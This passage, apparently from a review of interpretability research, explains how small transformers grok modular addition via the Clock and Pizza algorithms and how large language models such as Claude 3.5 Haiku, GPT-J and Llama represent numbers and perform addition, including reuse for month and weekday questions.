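Four more runs from different random starting weights also learned the algorithm, each using three or four frequencies, which differed between runs. Nanda and colleagues found variants of it in every network that generalised under weight decay, including some with two layers or a different modulus. Beckmann and Queloz use the circuit as an example of principled understanding, in which a general procedure replaces stored facts. The circuit meets the condition on relations unusually well, because adding 1 to any number turns its position by the same angle.

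### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, those the finished network used, they could look for them in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain in its answer scores, so it falls as the general circuit forms. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, which should disrupt answers that come from the circuit but leave memorised answers intact.

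The measures show training going through three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together. The model is learning the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises while training loss stays flat, so the model still gets the training pairs right but relies more and more on the circuit to do so. Restricted loss starts to fall. Performance on the test pairs hardly changes.
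- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrink sharply as the memorised answers disappear, and test loss suddenly drops.

The general circuit was therefore largely in place before the test scores improved. For thousands of epochs, the remaining parts of the memorised solution made the model answer unseen pairs incorrectly. Someone who had tested only the model's behaviour at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that it had learned nothing general.

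Weight decay, which penalises large weights, seems to drive the change. A memorised solution needs more weight for every additional pair, while the circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are, so with enough data the circuit needs less. The experiments fit this explanation. Models trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised straight away, and those trained on 10% or 20% hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, grokking didn't occur. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, Varma and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of competing circuits and used it to predict two new effects, which they then observed. One was ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data. The other was semi-grokking,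 a late jump to only partial accuracy. Their theory explains which solution the network ends up with, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) addresses how long the transition takes.

Researchers need to understand the finished circuit before they can use progress measures of this kind to track its growth. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. The circuit's parts may also not develop at the same pace. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition, the circle in the output weights typically becomes visible before the one in the input embeddings has settled.

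### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues asked whether networks always learn the Clock algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with normal attention and some with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight. With constant attention, the attention layer can add the two numbers' positions but can't multiply them. These networks still learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

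Zhong and colleagues called their method the Pizza algorithm. It begins with the midpoint between the positions of $a$ and $b$, which has the coordinates

$$\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

where $w_k$ is now $2\pi k/59$. The part in the large brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network has to work out which line a midpoint is closest to, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

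This takes absolute values instead of multiplication. For any angle $t$, $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, so a network can double the half-angle in the formula and recover the angle of the sum. ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can easily produce absolute values in pairs. The score for each candidate comes out as

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

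This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The factor makes the score uninformative when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one constant-attention network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

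Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the two algorithms apart. The score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$ in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. They measured this with distance irrelevance, which runs from 0, where the difference completely determines the score, to 1. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the normal one 0.85. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effect of nudging the representation of $a$ with the effect of nudging that of $b$. The effects should match if the network averages the two, and they matched almost perfectly with constant attention (99.4%) but not with normal attention (33.4%). When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its answer scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

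They also built networks whose attention was partly constant and partly normal. As the normal share grew, the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and around a tenth of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for circles. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used.

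### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

This was hard to settle because the original account had a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP layer outputs but not how its ReLU neurons produce it. The paper's explanation is that the layer performs numerical integration, approximating an integral by adding up values at many points.

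He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how the neurons could do this together. They studied a network with no attention and 512 neurons. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and had a phase $\phi$ that set where its wave began. Their theory uses neurons that square their input, which makes the algebra easier than with ReLU. Such a neuron receives $\cos(w_k a+\phi) + \cos(w_k b+\phi)$, and the square of that contains

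$$2\cos(w_k a+\phi)\cos(w_k b+\phi) = \cos(w_k(a+b)+2\phi) + \cos(w_k(a-b))$$

The first term on the right contains the sum, and the second is noise. The neuron then contributes to the score of candidate $c$ in proportion to $\cos(w_k c+2\phi)$. He and colleagues found that each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, and that the phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle. This even spread makes the noise terms cancel when the neurons' contributions are added, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote.

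If one carries the algebra through for the whole group of neurons, including the other terms in the square, the total is proportional to

$$\cos^2\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This is the Pizza score with a square in place of the absolute value, and it is also weak when the two numbers being added are on opposite sides of the circle. So neurons that add two waves and apply a simple nonlinear function implement something like the Pizza algorithm without any specialized mechanism.

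McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. A prime modulus such as 113 has no such exact sets, so the networks use approximate ones. At frequency 14, for instance, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so the set contains the right answer and numbers 8 or 16 away from it.

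McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers. In every architecture, the input to nearly all first-layer neurons was close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$. They also proved that random frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones when their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at that rate.

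Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the pure Clock doesn't occur in practice. They plotted the inputs to neurons that shared a frequency, for every pair of numbers. A Clock should give a circle, because attention would already have combined the angles, while a Pizza should give a filled disc. Both the Clock network and the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released gave a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks themselves, and the two kinds of transformer were again very similar. They also proved that if first-layer neurons take the simple form McCracken and colleagues describe, and treat the two inputs alike, the result must be a disc or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), not the Clock's circle.

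Some of their own results suggest that normal-attention and constant-attention networks may still differ. Gradient symmetricity separated most, but not all, normal-attention networks from constant-attention ones. In the normal-attention networks, a few neurons also received a term that already contained the sum, which means that attention did some multiplication before the MLP layer. The difference is therefore one of degree, since the neurons do most of the multiplication in both kinds of network and normal attention does a little.

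The finding is also compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues reported. They found the sine and cosine of the sum in the neurons' outputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the neurons' inputs. The circles, the few key frequencies and the comparison with each candidate answer still hold. The account of how the network gets from two positions to one has changed, with the MLP layer now doing most of what the Clock account assigned to attention. In both accounts the network represents a number in the same way, so the change has limited bearing on whether it forms concepts.

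### Why training finds circles

Fourier features suit modular addition, but that doesn't explain why training finds them. He and colleagues trace each neuron's frequency to its random initial weights, which contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows much faster than the rest and becomes dominant. This would explain why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies in each run. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead derives the preference for Fourier features from statistics of the training pairs, without assuming in advance that waves are relevant.

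Training also affects how widely the circuit is spread across neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules, which are ways of updating the weights, and finds the same periodic computation in anything from a small group of neurons to nearly all of them. The size of the circuit depended heavily on the learning rule and very little on the random starting weights. Two networks can therefore use the same algorithm even if only one has a compact circuit that is easy to find.

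The approach also extends to modular multiplication. Apart from zero, every number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this fact to analyse a transformer that learned modular multiplication, whose weights had looked disorderly in the ordinary Fourier analysis. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) adapts the addition experiment to number tokens from two artificial languages. Queloz and Beckmann describe a comparable addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta that was not trained specifically to add.

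## How does a large language model add two numbers?

A general-purpose language model learns to add from ordinary text, where sums are mixed in with prices, dates and page numbers. In the most detailed trace of such a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Researchers studying open models have instead described addition as a collection of simple rules, as rotation around circles, or as separate work on each digit. It matters whether these descriptions are compatible, because a model that adds only by unrelated tricks may have no internal state that stands for 95.

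### The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The rough pathway starts with features for the approximate size of each number, such as one that Lindsey and colleagues label "add something near 57". These features activate a lookup-table feature, which fires for a particular combination of inputs and promotes the matching result. The one in this pathway fires when the model adds a number near 36 to one near 60, and it promotes a feature for sums near 92.

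The exact pathway computes the last digit of the sum, regardless of the numbers' size. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 together activate a different lookup-table feature, which promotes features for sums ending in 5. The lookup-table feature works like one entry in the addition table that children memorise.

Neither pathway is enough by itself. Many numbers are near 92, and many end in 5, but only 95 ends in 5 and lies within five of 92. The estimate can therefore be off by a few units without affecting the answer. The model also needs no separate carrying step, because the estimate comes from the whole numbers and so already includes the 1 carried from 6+9. When asked, however, Claude describes carrying the 1. The division into two pathways is a simplification, since Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision. All the paths feed into features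 for sums ending in 95.

### How operand plots show what a feature does

Ameisen and colleagues identified these features with operand plots, similar to ones that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had drawn for single neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. An operand is one of the numbers in a sum. To make a plot, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded one feature's activity at the equals sign. Each point in the resulting square grid is one sum, and its shade shows how active the feature was. The plot shows the feature's activity on every one of these sums, much like the pictures of neurons in the networks that drew skulls.

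| Feature fires when | Pattern in the operand plot |
|---|---|
| One number is near 57 | One broad stripe, horizontal or vertical |
| One number ends in 9 | Thin stripes, ten apart |
| One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | A single patch |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Separate points in a regular grid, ten apart |
| The sum is near 92 | One diagonal band |
| The sum ends in 5 | Parallel diagonal lines, ten apart |

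The diagonals appear because pairs with the same sum, such as 40+52 and 41+51, lie along a diagonal of the grid.

The model needs lookup-table features because it can't get from stripes to diagonals in one step. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold. Suppose $f(a)$ is what it receives from the first number and $g(b)$ what it receives from the second, and it should fire for every pair that sums to 5. For the pairs 1+4 and 2+3,

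$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

If the feature's total input is above the threshold for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature would also fire for a pair that doesn't sum to 5. Lookup-table features avoid this problem because each covers only a narrow combination, and later features can collect all the combinations that give the same result.

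To test whether the pathways were separate, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 in this way weakened the exact pathway but left the rough one mostly intact. Suppressing the rough features for the two numbers disrupted the estimate but left the last digit's pathway alone. With the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6+6, but the model answered 91. These experiments therefore support the separation of the pathways better than they support any simple explanation of which wrong digit appears.

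The same structure extends beyond this one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed connections between features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Features for single numbers generally fed lookup-table features, which fed features for sums. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

### Simple rules in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues argue that models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each make plausible answers more likely. They studied Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on all four basic arithmetic operations.

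Patching first identified which parts of each model affected the answer. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers did most of the remaining computation. In Llama3-8B, this circuit accounted for 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. A simple classifier could read the answer at the final position only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model.

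Within those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers. Many of them fired in patterns a person could describe. One neuron fired on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226−68, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others detected properties of the inputs, such as whether the first number was even, and passed this information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of rule and wrote a program that matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type.

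Removing the neurons for one type of rule at a time lowered accuracy on sums that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. Removing neurons for several of the rules that applied to a given sum had a larger effect, and lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. No single rule is essential, but the rules together largely determine the answer.

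Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier method that these rules might have replaced. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the rules already produced most correct answers at the earliest stage when the model could do arithmetic well. The final set of rules then built up gradually, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. They conclude that models neither memorise every sum nor follow a robust algorithm. But they acknowledge that people chose the categories of rule, and a person looking for separate rules might miss a structure that connects them.

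### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B adding two numbers below 100, and argue that all three use a form of the Clock algorithm.

They built on work by Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that a version of GPT-2 trained further on addition relied on Fourier features, as the small modular networks do. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) reports that the features with long periods track a number's approximate size, while those with short periods track properties such as whether it is odd.

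Kantamneni and Tegmark added a straight line to the circles. They model the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

where $C$ is a matrix they fit to the model's activations. With only one circle, this would be an ordinary helix, since the number moves along a line as it goes round. With four, it is a generalised helix described by nine coordinates. To add, the model would combine the angles on each circle. For 36 and 59, that gives:

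| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Property of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which has the same position on all four circles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching, which meant giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then replacing the model's state for that number with the helix's approximation of its state for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's real state and 3.1 for a curve without circles. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. Removing the helix from the model's state did about as much damage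 as removing the whole state. These results show that GPT-J uses the circles to add, which a good fit alone wouldn't establish.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the helix through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for both numbers to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. But they couldn't determine how the middle layers combine the two helices, which is the central step of the Clock algorithm. For the small modular networks, later work revised the explanation of this step but kept the circular representations. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses additional methods.

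The straight line alone does not explain how accurately GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark added positions on the line and took the nearest number, which gave the right answer for under 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J got over 80% right. They found that the line fitted GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit), but neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that small errors change the answer. On a circle of period 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, which leaves more room for error.

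### One digit at a time

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes the circles as representing digits. Levy and Geva trained probes, simple functions that read a property from a model's activations, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe placed one digit of a number on a circle with ten positions. Together, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers held out from training in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes that read the whole value from one large circle were right less than 1% of the time.

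Llama stores each number from 0 to 999 as one token, so its input doesn't separate the digits, while Mistral receives one digit at a time. The similar results suggest that digit circles don't depend on how a model splits up text.

On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Levy and Geva then turned the model's state for one digit halfway round its circle, which should add 5 to that digit without carrying and so change 375 to 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, but came close in about half of cases. When they instead shifted the number along a straight line, under 1% of attempts succeeded. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact answers suggests that the model also keeps the number in some other form.

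In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the model, which stores numbers as digits, also adds them digit by digit. They looked for neurons whose activity varied with the pair of digits in one column, such as the 7 and 1 in the units column of 347+231. They then replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity during a second sum. Copying the activity of the units neurons from 261+512, which equals 773, should change the answer to 347+231 from 578 to 573.

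Copying the units neurons gave this kind of mixed answer in 51% of additions in Llama 3 8B, compared with 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the larger Llama 3 70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%, and around half for each digit in OLMo 2 7B, another open model. When the intervention did not completely change the answer, it still mainly raised the probability of the intended digit. The columns are therefore at least partly separate.

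These digit circuits are much larger than the set of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient. In Llama 3 8B, they include about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons because they responded to the digits, so some of them may not affect the answer.

Yan examined when information about a sum becomes available in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model trained to follow instructions. The form of the problem, such as whether both numbers were the same, was readable in early layers. Probes detected carries and identified the sum almost perfectly by layer 19. The accuracy of probes for individual digits of the answer levelled off later, after about layer 28. The answer first became the model's top choice between layers 23 and 31.

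The probes for the sum had an easier task than this suggests. Each distinguished only between sums in a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, where the last digit alone identifies the number. Their success therefore doesn't show that the model had a single state for the whole sum by layer 19. Probes also don't show whether later layers use the information they detect, so Yan's stages are better evidence of when information appears than of how the model adds.

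### Do these accounts conflict?

Part of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons in different terms. Suppose a neuron receives the input

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}\right)$$

where $s$ is the sum. The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. If the neuron's threshold is 0.9, it fires only for sums ending in 5, and its operand plot consists of parallel diagonal lines. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about the last digit, Kantamneni and Tegmark as a reading from a circle of period 10, and Baeumel and colleagues as part of the units circuit. All three descriptions would be correct.

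A neuron can also combine waves to make a lookup-table feature. If it receives one wave that peaks when $a$ ends in 6 and another that peaks when $b$ ends in 9, its total input is 2 for that combination and at most 1.81 for any other. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron fires only for that combination, so it acts as one entry in an addition table, like the feature in Claude. The circles would then be how the model stores the numbers, and the lookup table would be a way to add them.

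Some evidence suggests that real neurons work like this. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with combinations of waves and straight lines, and the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Baeumel and colleagues also looked at the most digit-sensitive neurons in Llama and found rules like those of Nikankin and colleagues, usually in the matching circuit. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. They call this analysis preliminary because they judged the patterns by eye.

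A representation of a number by its digits is also hard to distinguish from a helix. On a circle of period 100, the numbers from 30 to 39 occupy one tenth of a turn and those from 40 to 49 the next tenth, so a probe could read the tens digit from this circle even if the model had no separate circle for tens. The two representations differ at the boundaries between tens, since 39 and 40 are neighbours on the circle but have different tens digits.

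Other differences between the accounts are harder to attribute to wording. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude for sums that begin with 9 or 95, which don't repeat regularly and so don't fit a description in waves. The accounts also differ on when a model has the whole answer. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J builds a helix for the complete sum by about layer 18 and then reads the answer from it. In Claude, almost every feature before the last layers covers only part of the answer, such as its last digit or rough size. These findings could still be compatible, because each of the helix's nine coordinates also gives only part of the information needed to specify a sum such as 95. But Claude is a different model, and nobody has shown that its features read from a helix.

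The evidence that language models represent numbers in an organised way is stronger than the evidence that they add them by a single organised procedure. In the open models, similar numbers have related states, and changing those states changes the answer in a largely predictable way. This partly meets the conditions for a coherent concept that concern relations and control of the output. The steps that produce the sum are less organised, with many neurons contributing partial answers. Kumar and colleagues take such partial answers as a sign of fracture, but the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found seem less disconnected if they all use the same circular representations of numbers.

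### Carrying, and where accuracy falls

When people add on paper, they carry a 1 from the units column to the tens. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B does this inside its units circuit. While the model computed 347+231, which is 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with the activity from 347+415, where 7+5 gives 12. If those neurons had also sent a carry to the tens column, the answer would have become 582. The intervention mostly favoured answers like 572, in which the last digit changes but the tens digit doesn't. The model must therefore handle carries elsewhere, but Baeumel and colleagues didn't find where.

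This result also helps to compare the digit account with the one from Claude. If Llama selected the number ending in 2 closest to a precise estimate of 578, it would favor 582, which is four away, over 572, which is six away. Llama instead favors 572, which fits better with computing the tens digit separately. However, a coarse estimate could still produce 572, and Claude may work differently from Llama.

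GPT-J got 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98%. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28%. Forgetting to carry doesn't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark reasoned that it would make them especially common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, but they weren't more common in those cases.

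Another possible explanation is that GPT-J sometimes fails to choose correctly between numbers such as 85, 95 and 105, which all get high scores because they have the same position on the circle of period 10. GPT-J is also slightly biased toward smaller numbers, which would explain why its answers are more often too low than too high. Nikankin and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama3-8B. The sums it got wrong had enough relevant rules, but the neurons for those rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support than in the sums it got right.

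Adding a third number makes carrying harder, because the carry can be 0, 1 or 2. The difficulty is greatest for models that write one digit at a time from left to right, such as Gemma 2 9B, because they must choose each digit before writing the ones that determine the carry. When Gemma was about to write the hundreds digit of a sum, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for that digit, which lasted to the final layer. They also found a group for the tens digit, which shrank sharply after a few layers, but none for the units digit. In earlier research, they found that models look only one digit ahead to allow for a carry. With two numbers, this is enough unless the digits in the next column add up to 9, which happens for one in ten random pairs. With three numbers, it is not enough when the column's total ends in 8 or 9, which happens one time in five.

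Levy and Geva tested sums of four to eight numbers on Llama 3 8B, which can write a whole three-digit answer at once. It got about half of the sums of seven two-digit numbers right. Most of its wrong answers on seven-number sums were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across the different lengths, about 80% of errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last one. This is what one would expect if the model worked on the digits separately. If it added by moving along a number line, its errors would cluster just above and below the right answer.

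Accuracy also differs greatly between models of similar size. On sums of two numbers with one to six digits, Yan measured 97% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 85% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 83% for Qwen3-8B and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are small open models, so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

### Why different models learn similar representations

The periods 2, 5 and 10 recur in very different models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of numbers, the lists of values with which a model first represents each token. They found peaks at these periods in every system they examined, including DeepSeek-V3, language models that aren't transformers, and word embeddings that predate transformers. Even a count of how often each number occurs in text had the same peaks, presumably because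 people write round numbers more often.

A peak is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic. Fu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a simple classifier predicted a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the classifier from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy). A transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85 for the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit. An LSTM (an older kind of network) trained on the same text had a larger peak at period 10 but scored no better than chance.

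This can happen because a peak depends only on averages. If numbers ending in 5 differ on average from numbers ending in 6, the embeddings will have a peak at period 10. But the numbers within each group may vary so much that the groups overlap and no simple classifier can separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that a peak is necessary for separation but not sufficient. Their criticism applies mainly to studies that rely on peaks alone, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark also changed the circles and observed the effect on the answer.

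To find out what teaches a model to separate the groups, Fu and colleagues altered the training text:

- When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the score for the last digit fell from 85 to chance.
- When they moved sequences of numbers into unrelated texts, it fell to 29.
- When they prevented the model from seeing more than one number at a time, it fell to 45.

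Models learn about a number from both the surrounding words and nearby numbers. Classifiers predicted a number's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 at near-chance accuracy, so the model had learned the properties that matter in base 10 rather than divisibility in general.

Training on sums alone can lead to the same representation, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Fu and colleagues used tokens of up to three digits. In a nine-digit sum, each token of the answer is the sum of two tokens and any carry, modulo 1,000, so the model has to learn modular addition. In every run, it learned clearly separated groups for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When both numbers and their sum fitted into single tokens, the model didn't need modular addition. The representations then varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and one run never learned to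 generalise.

The base also affected which remainders the models learned. Models trained to add in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 learned in base 10. Models trained in base 16 learned no such remainders, and their peaks fell at arbitrary periods. Fu and colleagues attribute this to how addition modulo 10 or 15 splits into independent problems with smaller moduli, such as 2 and 5 for 10, while addition modulo 16 doesn't.

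## Is the same addition mechanism reused across tasks?

A person who can add uses the same skill to total a bill and to work out which month comes six months after August. A language model that used a separate mechanism for each of these problems would have no general concept of addition. Experiments on prompts like "36+59=" can't show whether the mechanism is shared across tasks, because the prompts are all plainly sums. Researchers have therefore looked for the same mechanism in questions about dates, journal citations, computer code and sums written out in words. They have found a good deal of reuse in the addition step, but models are less reliable at turning a problem into numbers or turning the sum into the required answer.

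### Counting months in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" using ordinary base-10 addition. It treats August as 8, computes 6+8=14, and only then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so Llama could have started at August and moved six places round to February. That would be addition modulo 12, much like the modular addition that small transformers learn.

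Llama's mistakes suggest that it doesn't answer by moving round a circle, where going from December to January would be no harder than any other step. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 68% when the sum was between 13 and 24. On questions about times on a 24-hour clock, its accuracy fell from 100% to 81% when the answer went past midnight.

To find where the model combines the month with the number of months, the researchers used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that hold one piece of information, such as the starting month. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If certain directions hold the starting month, then copying only what lies along them from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer as if the question were "two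 months after October", and it should say December. In symbols, the altered state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_o + R\left(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o\right)$$

where $h_o$ is the residual stream for the original prompt, $h_c$ is the residual stream for the other prompt, and the columns of $R$ are the chosen directions. The part in brackets is the difference between the two prompts along those directions, so everything else stays the same. The search adjusts $R$, but not the model, until the swaps produce the expected answers as often as possible. The researchers then test it on new pairs of prompts.

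At most 16 of the 4,096 directions were enough for each piece of information. Swapping the starting month at the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, produced the expected answer 93% of the time, and swapping the number of months did so 98% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month alone mostly stopped working, while swapping the result began to work, so this MLP appears to combine the starting month and the number of months. Feucht and colleagues ran separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain sums, and found the same location each time. For plain sums, the two inputs were harder to separate, and swapping one of them worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

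The researchers could detect the circle of months at the word "August" in every part of the network. At the last token, where the model works out the answer, they couldn't reliably detect it until about layer 22, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

### Exchanging states between sums and months

Copying a model's state from one task into another gives stronger evidence than searching for directions that produce the expected answers, because such a search may succeed without revealing what the directions represent. Feucht and colleagues copied the model's state for "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model answers such questions by adding ordinary numbers, it should say February (month 14, counting from January), whatever the original question was. It gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. For weekdays and hours,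 it gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

Feucht and colleagues also copied states in the opposite direction, from month problems into ordinary sums. Copying the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should make the model write 14 (8 + 6). This produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They suggest that Llama leaves out the hundreds digit when it computes with months, because those sums are always small.

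These exchanges also rule out a circle of 12 at this stage. Sums of 3 and 15 both stand for March, so they would be the same point on such a circle, but month questions with these two sums made the model write different numbers.

They also help explain the model's errors. When Llama named the wrong month, copying its state into an addition problem still produced the right total in 63% of cases. For example, it could get "twenty months after October" wrong even though it had correctly computed 10 + 20 = 30. Many of its errors must therefore arise when it converts the sum back into a month.

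### The 28 addition neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write most strongly to the directions holding the sum. They found 28 for plain addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. By the same criterion, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

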